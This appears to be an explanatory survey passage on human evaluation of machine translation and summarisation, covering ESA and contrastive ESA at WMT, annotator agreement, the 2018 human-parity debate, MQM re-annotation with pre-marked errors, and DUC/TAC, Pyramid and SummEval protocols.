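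To validate ESA, the researchers reused English to German translations from WMT's 2023 contest, taking about 200 segments from each of 12 systems and one human translation. Bilingual annotators judged these segments with ESA, and a group of translators later repeated the work. Ten professionals with MQM experience judged the same segments with MQM. The researchers compared the resulting rankings with the one from WMT's own MQM annotations, which a separate group of experts had made in 2023.

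The thirteen sets of translations form 78 pairs, and ESA and the new MQM annotations each put 74 of them (94.9%) in the same order as WMT's MQM. DA+SQM did clearly worse and placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while WMT's MQM put it alone at the top. Scores calculated from the ESA marks with an MQM-like formula gave a ranking that matched WMT's MQM less well than the ranking from the annotators' own scores.

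ESA was faster than MQM, with a median time per paragraph of 29 seconds against 38. Averaging the annotators' individual medians gives 34 seconds for ESA and 49 for MQM.

The researchers also replaced parts of some translations with random words to check whether annotators were paying attention. With ESA, the original scored higher than the damaged version in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM. But ESA annotators highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, compared with 76% for MQM annotators. Many ESA annotators seem to have noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it. ESA scores may therefore be more trustworthy than ESA marks, which matters to anyone who uses the marks to train or test an automatic error detector.

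The choice of standard favoured MQM in this comparison, so ESA's result is strong. But the study covered only one language pair, and matching the order of 13 systems is much easier than matching scores for single segments. For segment scores, no protocol's correlation with WMT's MQM exceeded 0.25. The number of errors marked also depended heavily on the annotators. WMT's experts marked 3.37 per segment and the new MQM group 0.53, although the two groups ranked the systems almost identically.

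WMT adopted ESA in 2024, using professional annotators. In 2025, it used MQM for two of the language pairs that people judged and ESA for the rest.

### Contrastive ESA

An ESA annotator sees one translation at a time and has to reread the source for each system. An annotator who first notices a mistake in the fifth translation of a document may have missed it in the first four, and most annotation tools have not let annotators go back.

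Zouhar and colleagues' contrastive ESA (cESA) puts several translations of a document side by side. Annotators highlight minor and major errors in each one, then score every segment of every translation. They can return to earlier screens and change their answers. The scores are absolute rather than rankings, so researchers can simply average them.

ESA's guidelines had described only four points on the scale: 0 (nonsense), 33 (substantial issues), 66 (small issues) and 100 (perfect). In cESA, scores go up in steps of 5, and each belongs to a band:

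| Score | Meaning and style | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | All the meaning, perfectly natural | Little or no proofreading |
| 65–80 | Minor inaccuracies, slightly awkward | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Main ideas only, uneven style | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Frequent misreadings or omissions | Major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Meaning violated or large parts missing | Complete retranslation |

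WMT had moved to a continuous scale in 2017 to get finer judgements, but this scale has only 21 possible values. In a questionnaire, annotators preferred the stepped scale and, more strongly, the detailed descriptions. The guidelines also set rules for particular cases, such as giving 0 to a translation in the wrong language and treating added text that the source doesn't support as a major error.

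Zouhar and colleagues tested the new guidelines without the side-by-side display in a small study. Professional translators judged English to Japanese translations with ESA and with a version of cESA that showed one output at a time. The average difference between two annotators' scores for the same translation was 15.9 points with ESA and 13.4 with cESA. With cESA, the translators marked more errors (3.5 per segment instead of 2.8) but took longer (167 seconds per segment instead of 151). Zouhar and colleagues also report a more stable ranking with cESA, but their figures for stability are almost the same, at 0.964 for ESA and 0.962 for cESA.

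In the main study, annotators judged nine systems and a human translation on 97 segments, with one to four outputs on the screen:

| Outputs shown | Time per segment | Errors marked per segment | Time per error | Average gap between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 40.5 s | 20.0 points |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 42.2 s | 19.0 points |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 35.3 s | 17.0 points |
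| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 38.2 s | 19.0 points |

Showing three outputs gave the shortest time and the smallest gap. The ranking was also slightly more stable, as random subsets of the data reproduced the full ranking better (0.813, against 0.802 with one output). The researchers therefore recommend showing three.

The 31% reduction, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, is measured against cESA with one output, although the paper presents it as a saving over standard ESA. In the small study, cESA with one output was about a tenth slower than ESA. If the same difference held in the main study, the saving over ESA would be nearer a quarter. Annotators also marked fewer errors with three outputs on the screen, so some of the saved time came from doing less marking. Time per error fell by only 13%. Annotation time fell from 81 seconds to 43 for news, but did not fall for social media posts.

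Showing translations together could also distort the scores. The annotators saw each system's translation of a document in several combinations, so the researchers could test for this in three ways.

The distribution of scores barely changed with a translation's position on the screen, but the researchers shuffled the order anyway in case annotators examined the first translation more closely than the last.

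If two translations share a mistake, an annotator who has found it in one will easily find it in the other. A translation might therefore receive more error marks and a lower score when it appears next to similar translations than when it appears next to different ones. On average, the score was only 0.2 points lower, and in some configurations it was higher.

A mediocre translation may look worse beside an excellent one. This effect was small but appeared in every configuration, lowering scores by about 0.5 points on average. With three outputs, the reduction was 0.6 points when the researchers measured the strength of the neighbouring translations by the best of them, and 1.4 points when they used the average.

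Zouhar and colleagues consider the last effect harmless because it is smaller than most differences between systems and because chance decides which systems appear together. The second reason is better, since the top two systems in their results with three outputs were only 0.6 points apart, and the effect could have reversed their order if one had regularly appeared with stronger systems.

The ranking was similar however many outputs annotators saw, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Algharb were always in the top two places. The human translation moved more than most, from fifth place when annotators saw one output to third when they saw three.

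### The 2026 contest

WMT says it used contrastive ESA for its 2026 contest, with three outputs on the screen and the rest of the document in view. Its published plan covered 23 language pairs, including Czech to German and English to Ligurian. Annotators judged translations of spoken material against the original video and translations of social media posts against screenshots. Some texts came with instructions, such as to write formally or to keep the code in a software file intact, and failing to follow them counted as an error.

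In earlier years the organisers used automatic scores to decide which systems were good enough for people to judge. In 2026 they planned for people to judge every system except broken ones. They proposed using dynamic sampling to make this possible, but didn't explain how they would choose which translations to show. The choice matters because of the stronger-neighbour effect. If strong systems appear together more often than they would by chance, their scores could fall slightly and their lead could look smaller than it is.

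*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the published data, which include 102,060 annotated items, 48 systems and 561,481 marked errors, about half of them major. In the 16 language pairs it studies, 383 annotators took part, and none supplied more than 3.8% of the annotations.

The new guidelines make it risky to compare scores across years. For example, entrants in another 2026 WMT contest had to detect error-free segments, which WMT defined partly by a minimum cESA score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, had only older ESA data to tune their detector. They couldn't know whether the best cut-off for 2025 would suit 2026, so they looked for a range within which the exact cut-off made little difference.

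### From scores to ranks and clusters

A system's score is an average of its segment scores, but the result depends on whether the scores are averaged within each document first, because WMT's documents differ greatly in how many segments they contain. In 2026 annotators judged each spoken document as one item, while a software document could have up to 37 segments. Suppose a system scores 87 on each of the 25 segments of a software document and 63 on a spoken document. The average over all 26 segments is 86, while the average of the two document scores is 75.

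Kanojia and colleagues found that the ranking changed depending on whether scores were averaged over segments or within each document first. Their contest entry, a set of translations chosen from the output of seven language models, did badly on spoken material. It scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 when averaged over segments, but scored 67.4 and came 20th when averaged within each document first. With the same change, machine translations that people had corrected rose from eighth to second, while translations that people had written from scratch stayed first. It is unclear from the published data which average is official. Either can be defended. Averaging over segments gives most weight to documents with many segments, while averaging over documents gives a single spoken item as much weight as a whole software file.

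A ranking by average score also doesn't show whether a small lead is due to luck. Researchers therefore group systems into clusters. They compare every pair of systems with a statistical test and draw a line in the ranking wherever each system above the line is significantly better than each one below it. Systems between two lines count as tied. In their validation of ESA, Kocmi and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test with a significance level of 0.05. This test pools the segment scores of two systems, sorts them, and checks whether one system's scores rank higher than chance would explain.

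For systems judged on the same segments, they recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead. It is based on the difference between the two systems' scores on each segment. A difficult sentence lowers both scores but doesn't change the difference, so the test can detect smaller gaps. In the 2026 contest, however, annotators judged overlapping but different sets of segments for different systems, and the test can use only the segments that both systems share. Kanojia and colleagues also restricted their comparisons to shared segments or documents, because a system that happened to receive easier texts would otherwise look better than it was.

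The number of clusters depends on the amount of data and how noisy it is, as well as on the systems. In the 2023 contest, annotators scored whole paragraphs for English to German, and DA+SQM produced far fewer clusters than MQM, leaving many systems tied. Two systems in the same cluster can still differ significantly. Suppose A scores 84, B 82 and C 80, and the test finds a significant difference between A and C but not between A and B or between B and C. No cluster boundary can be drawn between A and B or between B and C, so all three share a cluster even though A is significantly better than C.

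## Do translation annotators agree, and does the winner depend on who judges?

Microsoft researchers Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had reached parity with human translators, which they defined as no significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time and in random order.

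Under this definition, a poor evaluation makes parity easier to reach. Careless annotators give noisier scores, so a real difference must be larger to be statistically significant. Two teams re-evaluated the same translations that year with methods they expected to be more sensitive.

### The parity claim re-examined

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked eight professional translators to choose between the human and the machine version, with ties allowed. Four saw the Chinese source and chose the version that expressed its meaning better, while the other four saw only the English and chose the better English. All eight judged both whole articles and single sentences. The table shows how many judgements favoured each version, leaving out ties.

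| Question | Text shown | Human preferred | Machine preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 |
| Better English | Sentence | 106 | 66 |
| Better English | Article | 99 | 44 |

Only the judgements of meaning in single sentences, which come closest to Microsoft's protocol, showed no significant difference. Läubli and colleagues explain the change with a six-sentence article about an app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout. The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who reads only one sentence can't see that the name changes.

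The result for the meaning of whole articles is weaker than it looks, because four translators judged the same 50 articles and the significance test treats their 200 judgements as independent. The evidence for a preference for the human English is much stronger. That preference appears even in single sentences, so missing context can't be the only reason the crowd workers found no difference.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found that half of the test set's 2,001 Chinese sentences were human translations of English news. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so this half was unusually easy for the machine to translate. The sentences first written in Chinese did have a more varied vocabulary, with a 13% higher ratio of different words to total words.

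They showed five bilingual annotators each source sentence with the sentences around it and asked them to rank the human translation, Microsoft's and Google Translate's. For text first written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 on the TrueSkill scale and Microsoft's 1.20, a significant difference. For text first written in English, Microsoft's scored slightly higher, but not significantly so. Scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers showed the same pattern. The workers had rated the human translation about 5 points out of 100 higher on text first written in Chinese, a difference on the edge of significance, but the easier half of the test set, first written in English, had hidden it.

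Two of the five annotators were professional translators, and the other three were language-technology researchers. The professionals saw a gap of 1.05 between the human translation and Microsoft's, while the researchers saw a gap of 0.38, which wasn't significant. Agreement was low in both groups (kappa was 0.25 between the professionals and 0.13 among the researchers). Toral and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise, but five people are too few to be sure. One of the professionals was a native English speaker and all three researchers were native Chinese speakers, so the researchers may have been less sensitive to awkward English.

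### The same scale in different hands

Freitag and colleagues ran a larger test of how the choice of annotators affects the results. They collected new judgements from crowd workers and professional translators on translations from the 2020 WMT contest, including three human translations from English to German. Both groups used the same scale from 0 to 6, and a separate group of professionals marked errors with MQM. The table gives each translation's rank among the ten compared.

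| Translation | WMT's annotators, 0–100 | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Best machine system | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

WMT's annotators, a mixture of researchers and translators, ranked the human translation Human P last, below seven machine systems. The professionals ranked it above all seven, whichever protocol they used. On the 0 to 6 scale, the professionals gave it 4.32 and the best machine system 3.95, whereas the crowd workers gave it 5.04 and the best machine system 5.11. Results were similar for Chinese to English, where WMT's annotators scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine, while the professionals ranked both human translations above every machine system.

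The professionals produced almost the same ranking with a simple scale as with MQM, so the choice of annotators seems to have mattered more than the protocol. But the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because three professionals judged each segment, only one crowd worker did, and WMT had fewer than one usable rating per segment. Some of the disorder in the crowd workers' and WMT's rankings is probably noise from having less data.

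It is hard to decide which ranking is right without assuming which translations are better. Läubli and colleagues say they assumed that professional human translation was still better than machine translation, so they took a protocol's ability to detect the difference as a sign that it worked. Freitag and colleagues also treat the underrating of human translations as a fault in the crowd's judgements. That assumption was reasonable for the systems of 2018 and 2020, some of which translated the name of an app inconsistently within six sentences. But if machines became better than professionals, a researcher who relied on it would reject the protocols that correctly ranked the machines higher.

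### Human translations at WMT in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 human translations no longer reliably beat machine translations. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human translation was in the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs that included one. Neither objection to the 2018 study applies, because annotators saw each segment within its document and none of the source texts was itself a translation. From English to Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and the best machine 77.6. From English to Russian, the human translation came tenth with 70.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.4.

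Kocmi and colleagues offer two explanations besides better machine translation. The translators were professionals, but nobody polished their work as a publisher would. The annotators may also have preferred the style of the machine translations.

Their descriptions of the annotators suggest that the choice of judges also mattered. Professional translators, in one case together with linguists, judged six of the 15 pairs. Human translations reached the top cluster in five of these: English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese to Chinese. The exception was English to Chinese. Either a paid crowd of bilingual speakers or a university group that included linguists, researchers and students judged the other nine pairs. Among these nine, human translations reached the top cluster only in Egyptian Arabic, where most of the machine output was in the wrong variety of Arabic.

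This fits what Toral and Freitag found about professionals, but it doesn't prove that the annotators caused the difference, because each group judged different languages. Machines may be weaker in Estonian and Icelandic, which have few speakers, and some of the human translators may have been better than others. WMT would have to give the same translations to both kinds of annotator to settle the question.

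In 2026, translations that people wrote from scratch came first in the human scores, but the automatic evaluator in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave them an average rank of 13.3 within each language pair, compared with 1.3 for machine translations that people had corrected.

### How closely annotators agree

At WMT in 2025, all annotators for a language pair also judged the same set of translations so the organisers could compare their scores. The table gives the average correlation between two annotators and the gap in points between the best and worst translations in the official results for that language pair.

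| Language pair | Annotators | Correlation | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 3 | 0.96 | 78 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 4 | 0.85 | 93 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 0.69 | 77 |
| English–Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 | 11 |
| English–Serbian | 4 | 0.57 | 52 |
| English–Estonian | 8 | 0.53 | 51 |
| English–Italian | 7 | 0.51 | 26 |
| English–Russian | 6 | 0.36 | 27 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 7 | 0.35 | 13 |
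| English–Japanese | 40 | 0.28 | 21 |
| English–Chinese | 39 | 0.23 | 18 |
| English–Maasai | 4 | 0.17 | 9 |

Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement. The gap between systems predicts it better, which helps explain why agreement is highest for Egyptian Arabic, where many translations were in the wrong variety. In Maasai, even the human translation scored only 9.6 out of 100, so nearly all the scores were close to zero and there were few differences for annotators to agree on. The low figures for Japanese and Chinese show that agreement is weakest where the systems are close, which is also where a ranking depends most on careful judgement. They are therefore not evidence that those annotators were careless.

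Two annotators can also give almost equal average scores while barely agreeing on individual sentences. Nyalang and Debbarma (2026), in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok*, had three people rate 50 translations into Kokborok, a language of northeast India, from 1 to 5. A researcher of the language gave an average of 3.84 for accuracy and an untrained native speaker gave 3.64, but the kappa between them was 0.00, compared with 0.67 between the researcher and a linguist. With only one untrained rater, it is impossible to tell whether training made the difference or that speaker was unusual.

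Annotations can contain plain mistakes even when the correlation is moderate. For English to Serbian, where the correlation was 0.57, a translation researcher examined the WMT annotations and found that annotators had missed some words that don't exist in Serbian and marked some correct passages as errors. Serbian has two alphabets, and the task asked for Cyrillic. Annotators had marked every word of some Latin-script translations as wrong without looking for other errors, then given these translations scores from 10 to 90.

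The researcher re-annotated nine of the translations on 40 documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still clearly ahead of the human translation. The human translation, officially sixth, now looked about as good as GPT-4.1 and Shy-hunyuan-MT, which had been second and third. Claude 4 and one online system looked worse than their official scores, and a system that had written in Latin script looked better.

The researcher also marked exceptionally natural and idiomatic passages, which annotators don't do under MQM or ESA. These passages made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's, but 5.7% in the output of GemTrans, a mid-ranked system with many grammatical errors. Scores based only on errors don't reflect good solutions, so a cautious translation can rank above a better written one. These percentages, however, come from one person's judgement of one language.

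### Agreement on where the errors are

Annotators can give the same score for different reasons, so researchers also check whether they mark the same errors. Almaghout and colleagues did this with WMT's 2023 MQM data, its 2025 ESA data, and their own MQM annotations of web pages in 70 language pairs. Krippendorff's alpha for the 2023 MQM scores was well below 0.667, the lower of the usual thresholds. On the web pages, only a few pairs reached 0.667, including Russian to English and Chinese to English. Alpha was near zero or negative for English to Hindi and English to Thai.

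They measured agreement on the marks themselves with F1, which is twice the number of matching marks divided by the total number of marks the two annotators made. Its value depends on what counts as a match. Suppose one annotator highlights "renewed" and the other highlights "let the old bridge be renewed". F1 is 1 if any overlap counts as a match, and 0 if the marks must be identical. If F1 counts characters instead of marks, it is 2 × 7 / (7 + 29), or 0.39, because the annotators highlighted 7 and 29 characters and have 7 in common.

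| Agreement between people (F1) | 2023 MQM | 2025 ESA | Web pages, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Overlap, both say major | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Overlap, both say minor | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Both find no error | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

In the 2023 data, only about half of the marks matched another annotator's mark, even though sharing one character was enough to count as a match. Agreement was lower still when the category also had to match. It was 0.37 for mistranslation and 0.36 for omission, but 0.19 for awkward style, 0.18 for grammar and 0.07 for wording that doesn't suit the context. The low figure for grammar is surprising because grammar has firmer rules than style. It may be low because one annotator files a fault under grammar and another files the same fault under awkward style.

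Low agreement on minor errors matters more as systems improve, because good translations contain few major errors. In the 2023 data, annotators hardly ever agreed that a segment had no errors. These segments run to several paragraphs, so an annotator who looks long enough will usually find a phrase to object to.

Annotators agreed more closely in *LQM* (2026), which proposes a set of error categories based on linguistics. Two annotators' marks on 377 translations overlapped with an F1 of 0.82. F1 fell to 0.44 when the marks had to be identical, so the annotators mostly marked the same problems but disagreed about where they began and ended. They agreed less on an error's severity (kappa 0.43) than on its broad category (0.68), and severity determines most of an MQM score.

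### More time, more errors and a different winner

Some of this disagreement may come from annotators overlooking errors, and people with more skill and time should overlook fewer. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional translators re-examined English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 WMT contest. The translations came from the seven best machine systems and the human translation, with 497 segments from each.

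The translators used a new protocol called RATE. They assigned each error to one of about a dozen categories and rated its severity from 1 to 5, then gave the segment separate scores from 0 to 100 for accuracy and fluency. For comparison, a second group of in-house annotators judged the same translations with ESA. These annotators were native Russian speakers with advanced English, but they didn't need a translation degree or experience.

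For each group, Popov and colleagues calculated the average of the annotators' scores (for RATE, the mean of accuracy and fluency) and a penalty with the usual MQM weights for major and minor errors. For RATE, they counted severities 4 and 5 as major and 2 and 3 as minor, and ignored severity 1.

| Annotators | Errors per segment | Winner by score | Human translation's place | Winner by penalty | Human translation's place |
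|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, with ESA | 0.65 | Dubformer | 3 | Human | 1 |
| In-house, with ESA | 3.34 | Dubformer | 3 | Claude 3.5 | 4 |
| Professionals, with RATE | 4.66 | Human | 1 | Dubformer | 3 |

The winner depended on both the annotators and the formula, and neither had a consistent effect. The human translation did better by penalty than by score when WMT's annotators judged it, but better by score when the professionals did.

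The professionals' accuracy and fluency scores explain why their two rankings differ. They gave the human translation the highest fluency score, 87.1, with Dubformer second at 84.1. The human translation came third for accuracy with 80.8, behind Dubformer (83.7) and Claude 3.5 (82.4). Averaging the two scores gives fluency half the weight and puts the human translation ahead by less than 0.1 points. The penalty depends mostly on severe errors, and errors of meaning were more severe on average (3.9 out of 5) than other errors (2.7). Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines may have overtaken human translators in accuracy but not in fluency. The comparison covers one human translation and one language pair, so the result is as much about this translator as about translators in general.

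The professionals also separated the systems better. WMT's scores for these segments left seven of the eight translations tied, while the RATE scores formed seven clusters. Popov and colleagues report that the RATE penalty separates all eight, even Claude 3.5 (9.27) and the human translation (9.38), a surprisingly small gap to detect with 497 segments.

The study can't show which of its changes produced these results. The professionals had more expertise than the in-house annotators, trained specifically for RATE, used a more detailed protocol and took longer, with a median of 6.3 minutes per segment against 2.5. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford to have the same people use every protocol. They point out that the in-house annotators found five times as many errors as WMT's with nearly the same protocol, and suggest that the choice of annotators may matter more than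 the protocol. But the in-house annotators also had extra examples in their instructions, saw all eight translations of a segment together, and apparently spent more time on them. (The figure given for WMT's annotators is 34 seconds. It comes from earlier papers and equals the one that the designers of ESA reported for English to German, so it may not describe the Russian annotators.)

Finding more errors doesn't prove that an annotator judges better either, since a fussy annotator also marks more. In the study that introduced ESA, one MQM group marked six times as many errors as another, yet the two ranked the systems almost identically. As evidence that the professionals' extra marks are real errors, Popov and colleagues report that the professionals' marks covered 90% of the errors WMT's annotators had found, while WMT's covered only 21% of the professionals'. But their calculation counts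 a segment as fully covered when there are no marks to cover. WMT's annotators averaged fewer than one error per segment, so they probably left many segments unmarked, which would raise the 90% figure.

Popov and colleagues report agreement only for the in-house annotators, whose marks overlapped by 59%, so we don't know how well the professionals agreed with one another. Most of the team works at Yandex, whose translation system was among the eight, although it never placed higher than third in these comparisons.

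### Helping annotators to agree

One remedy is to show annotators two translations of the same text together, as contrastive ESA does. Song and colleagues tried this with MQM in 2025. According to Almaghout and colleagues, annotators then agreed more on which translation was better, marked translations more consistently, and recognized equally good translations more reliably. An annotator who dislikes a phrase can mark it in both translations, so the objection no longer counts against only one of them. Two annotators may still disagree about whether the phrase is an error.

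Another remedy is to have annotators review a translation in which errors are already marked. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) let professional annotators delete, change or add marks. The annotators didn't know whether the existing marks were their own, another person's or an automatic system's. The table shows what they did, as a percentage of the existing marks, for Chinese to English news.

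| Source of the existing marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Another annotator | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| Automatic system | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174% |

Even when annotators reviewed their own work, they added 30 new marks for every 100 old ones (41 for English to German). Much of the disagreement between annotators therefore comes from errors they miss on a first reading rather than from different opinions about what counts as an error.

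Riley and colleagues tested whether the second look improved quality by comparing annotations from separate sets of people. For English to German, F1 on shared characters was 0.32 between two first attempts and 0.39 between two re-annotated versions. Agreement on which of two translations was better, or whether they were equal, rose from 57% to 66%. The gains for Chinese to English were smaller, from 0.31 to 0.36 and from 53% to 57%. Agreement remains low despite these improvements, and the second look requires another round of paid work. A fairer test would compare it with spending the same money on another independent annotation and averaging the two.

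Automatic pre-marking removes the need for a first human annotator. Riley and colleagues found that it brought annotators' markings closer to the re-annotated human versions in nearly every comparison, and saved 12% of the time for Chinese to English and 2% for English to German. Almaghout and colleagues cite larger effects from a 2025 study by Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, in which ESA annotators marked 1.6 errors per segment with automatic help and 0.5 without it.

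The main objection is that pre-marking anchors annotators. They may accept a false mark because it is already there, or stop looking for errors once they have checked the existing marks. Higher agreement between two assisted annotators would then be poor evidence of quality, since both could be following the same automatic marks. Riley and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing assisted annotators with human annotations made without automatic marks.

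They also tested directly for anchoring. In one document per language pair, they added false major errors to one annotator's real marks. Each false error had a random category and covered one or two random words that none of the three original annotators had marked. Re-annotators left 13% of the false errors unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few people account for much of this, since the median annotator kept 9% and 14%, but one kept 79%. False marks from a real automatic system might be harder to reject, because they would usually look more plausible.

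These annotators showed less sign of having stopped looking for errors. People working from scratch marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. People who started from the automatic marks ended up with about 2.5 times as many errors as the systems for Chinese to English and 2.8 times as many for English to German, by a rough calculation from the percentages Riley and colleagues report. But these were professionals who use MQM regularly, and less experienced annotators may rely on the marks more.

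Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan reduced their annotation budget by 24% by leaving out segments in which the automatic system had found no errors. Skipping these segments avoids anchoring, but it also means that annotators can't correct errors the system missed. This could be a serious problem for Egyptian Arabic, because Almaghout and colleagues found that language models gave high scores to accurate translations in the wrong variety of Arabic, despite instructions to give them zero. A filter with the same weakness would treat those translations as error-free, so annotators would have no chance to catch the mistake.

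## How are summaries judged for content and readability?

Unlike a translator, a summariser has to leave out most of the source, and two competent people will leave out different things. Annotators therefore have to judge the choice of content as well as the prose. Many of the protocols for this go back to the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest between summarisation systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran from 2001, and to the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which succeeded it in 2008.

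### The DUC and TAC evaluations

Until 2004, DUC's assessors judged a summary's content by estimating how much of the information in a human-written reference summary it covered. Averages over many sets of articles gave a stable ranking, but a good summary could still lose marks because the person who wrote the reference had picked other facts. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2005* describes a new task meant to reduce this problem by using a question to narrow down what a good summary could contain. Each system received 25 to 50 newspaper articles and a question, such as what American tobacco companies did to expand overseas in the early 1990s, and had to answer it in at most 250 words.

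Ten NIST assessors judged the summaries. Each topic's assessor had written a summary on that topic, and had usually also chosen its articles and written its question. Assessors rated readability by answering five linguistic-quality questions, each on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| Linguistic quality | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Grammaticality | No ungrammatical sentences, capitalisation errors or stray formatting that make the text hard to read |
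| Non-redundancy | No needless repetition of sentences or facts, or of a name where a pronoun would do |
| Referential clarity | It is easy to tell who or what each phrase refers to, and what part they play in the story |
| Focus | Every sentence relates to the rest of the summary |
| Structure and coherence | The sentences build on one another instead of forming a heap of facts |

For content, assessors gave each summary a responsiveness score from 1 to 5, according to how much of its information helped to answer the question. In 2005 they had to use every score at least once per topic, so a 4 meant only that a summary was better than most of the others on that topic. Assessors found it hard to sort so many summaries into five groups, and NIST switched to the "very poor" to "very good" scale the next year.

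The results of one baseline show why NIST scored content and readability separately. The program copied the first 250 words of the most recent article. Among the 32 automatic systems, it ranked first on four of the five linguistic qualities but 29th on responsiveness. Its summaries read well because a journalist had written the text, but the opening of one article rarely answered a question about dozens of them.

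In 2006 NIST added a score for overall responsiveness, which covers content and readability together. Dang's *Overview of DUC 2006* reports that assessors gave this score last, as a "gut" reaction and without seeing their earlier scores. Many of them asked themselves, "How much money would I pay for this summary?" Microsoft Research's system was third of 35 for content, with 2.94, but 19th overall, with 2.16. Its score for structure and coherence was only 1.80. The University of Salerno's system was 32nd for content but 13th overall, and had the third-best score for structure and coherence. One assessor gave a summary on global warming a 3 for content and then a 5 overall. The overall score is probably closer to what a reader cares about, but each assessor decides how much weight to give readability.

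Assessors often disagreed about single summaries. In 2005 a second assessor scored responsiveness again for 20 topics, and Dang found that the scores for a given system and topic varied but the averages over topics hardly did. The correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.98, in large part because both assessors scored the human summaries far above all the machine ones. Among the automatic systems alone the correlation was 0.82, which is still high for 20 topics.

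TAC kept the same approach. In 2008, each system wrote one 100-word summary for each of two related sets of ten articles, the second for a reader who had already read the first set (Dang and Owczarzak, 2009, *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task*). Assessors judged 57 of the 71 entries by hand. NIST's *TAC2008 overview* lists a single score for readability, a score for overall responsiveness (again defined as how much the assessor would pay for the summary), and a separate measure of content called the Pyramid.

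### The Pyramid method

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004. *The Pyramid Method*, a later account by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the fact that summaries with different content can be equally good. The method therefore uses several reference summaries and gives more weight to facts that more of their writers included.

1. Several people summarise the same material.
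2. Annotators divide these reference summaries into content units, which are short statements of fact, and match up units that express the same fact in different words.
3. Each unit's weight is the number of references that contain it.
4. Annotators look for the units in a system's summary and add up the weights of those they find.
5. They divide this total by the highest total possible with the same number of units.

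The pyramid method is named for the shape of the result, since a few units appear in every reference summary and many appear in only one. Suppose four people summarise an article about a council's decision on a bridge, and a system writes, "On Tuesday the council voted to repair the bridge, which will close during the work."

| Content unit | Weight (references that contain it) | In the system's summary? |
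|---|---|---|
| The council voted to repair the bridge | 4 | Yes |
| The vote was 7 to 4 | 3 | No |
| The bridge will close during the work | 2 | Yes |
| The work will take a year | 2 | No |
| The vote was on Tuesday | 1 | Yes |

The summary contains units worth 4, 2 and 1, a total of 7. The best three units are worth 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, so the score is 7/9, or 0.78. Replacing the day of the vote with the count would raise the score to 1. If annotators only counted facts, both versions would get three out of five.

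Dividing by the best total for the same number of units favors very short summaries. A system that wrote only "The council voted to repair the bridge" would score 4/4 = 1. One correction is to divide by the best total for the average number of units in a reference. The weights in the table add up to 12, so the four references contain an average of three units each, and the short summary would score 4/9, or 0.44.

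The score doesn't cover readability, and it penalizes an invented fact no more than a true one that none of the references mentions. The method also takes a lot of work. Dang reports that each human summary at DUC in 2005 took about five hours to write. At that rate, writing four references for each of the 50 topics would take about 1,000 hours, not counting the time needed to identify units.

### Rating summaries from 1 to 5

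Asking annotators to score a summary shown with its article is much cheaper. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected such scores for 16 systems on 100 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The experts had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, so they knew the research well but weren't necessarily skilled editors.

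The criteria were coherence, consistency (meaning faithfulness to the article), fluency and relevance. The definition of coherence used the wording of DUC's question on structure and coherence, and the definition of fluency came from DUC's question on grammaticality. DUC also had a separate question about repetition, but here annotators were told to penalise redundancy under relevance.

Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts. In a second round, the three experts reviewed every summary on which any two of their scores differed by more than two points. If two of the scores were within a point of each other, only the third expert reviewed the summary; otherwise all three did. They could see one another's first scores. After this round, the experts' alpha was 0.71.

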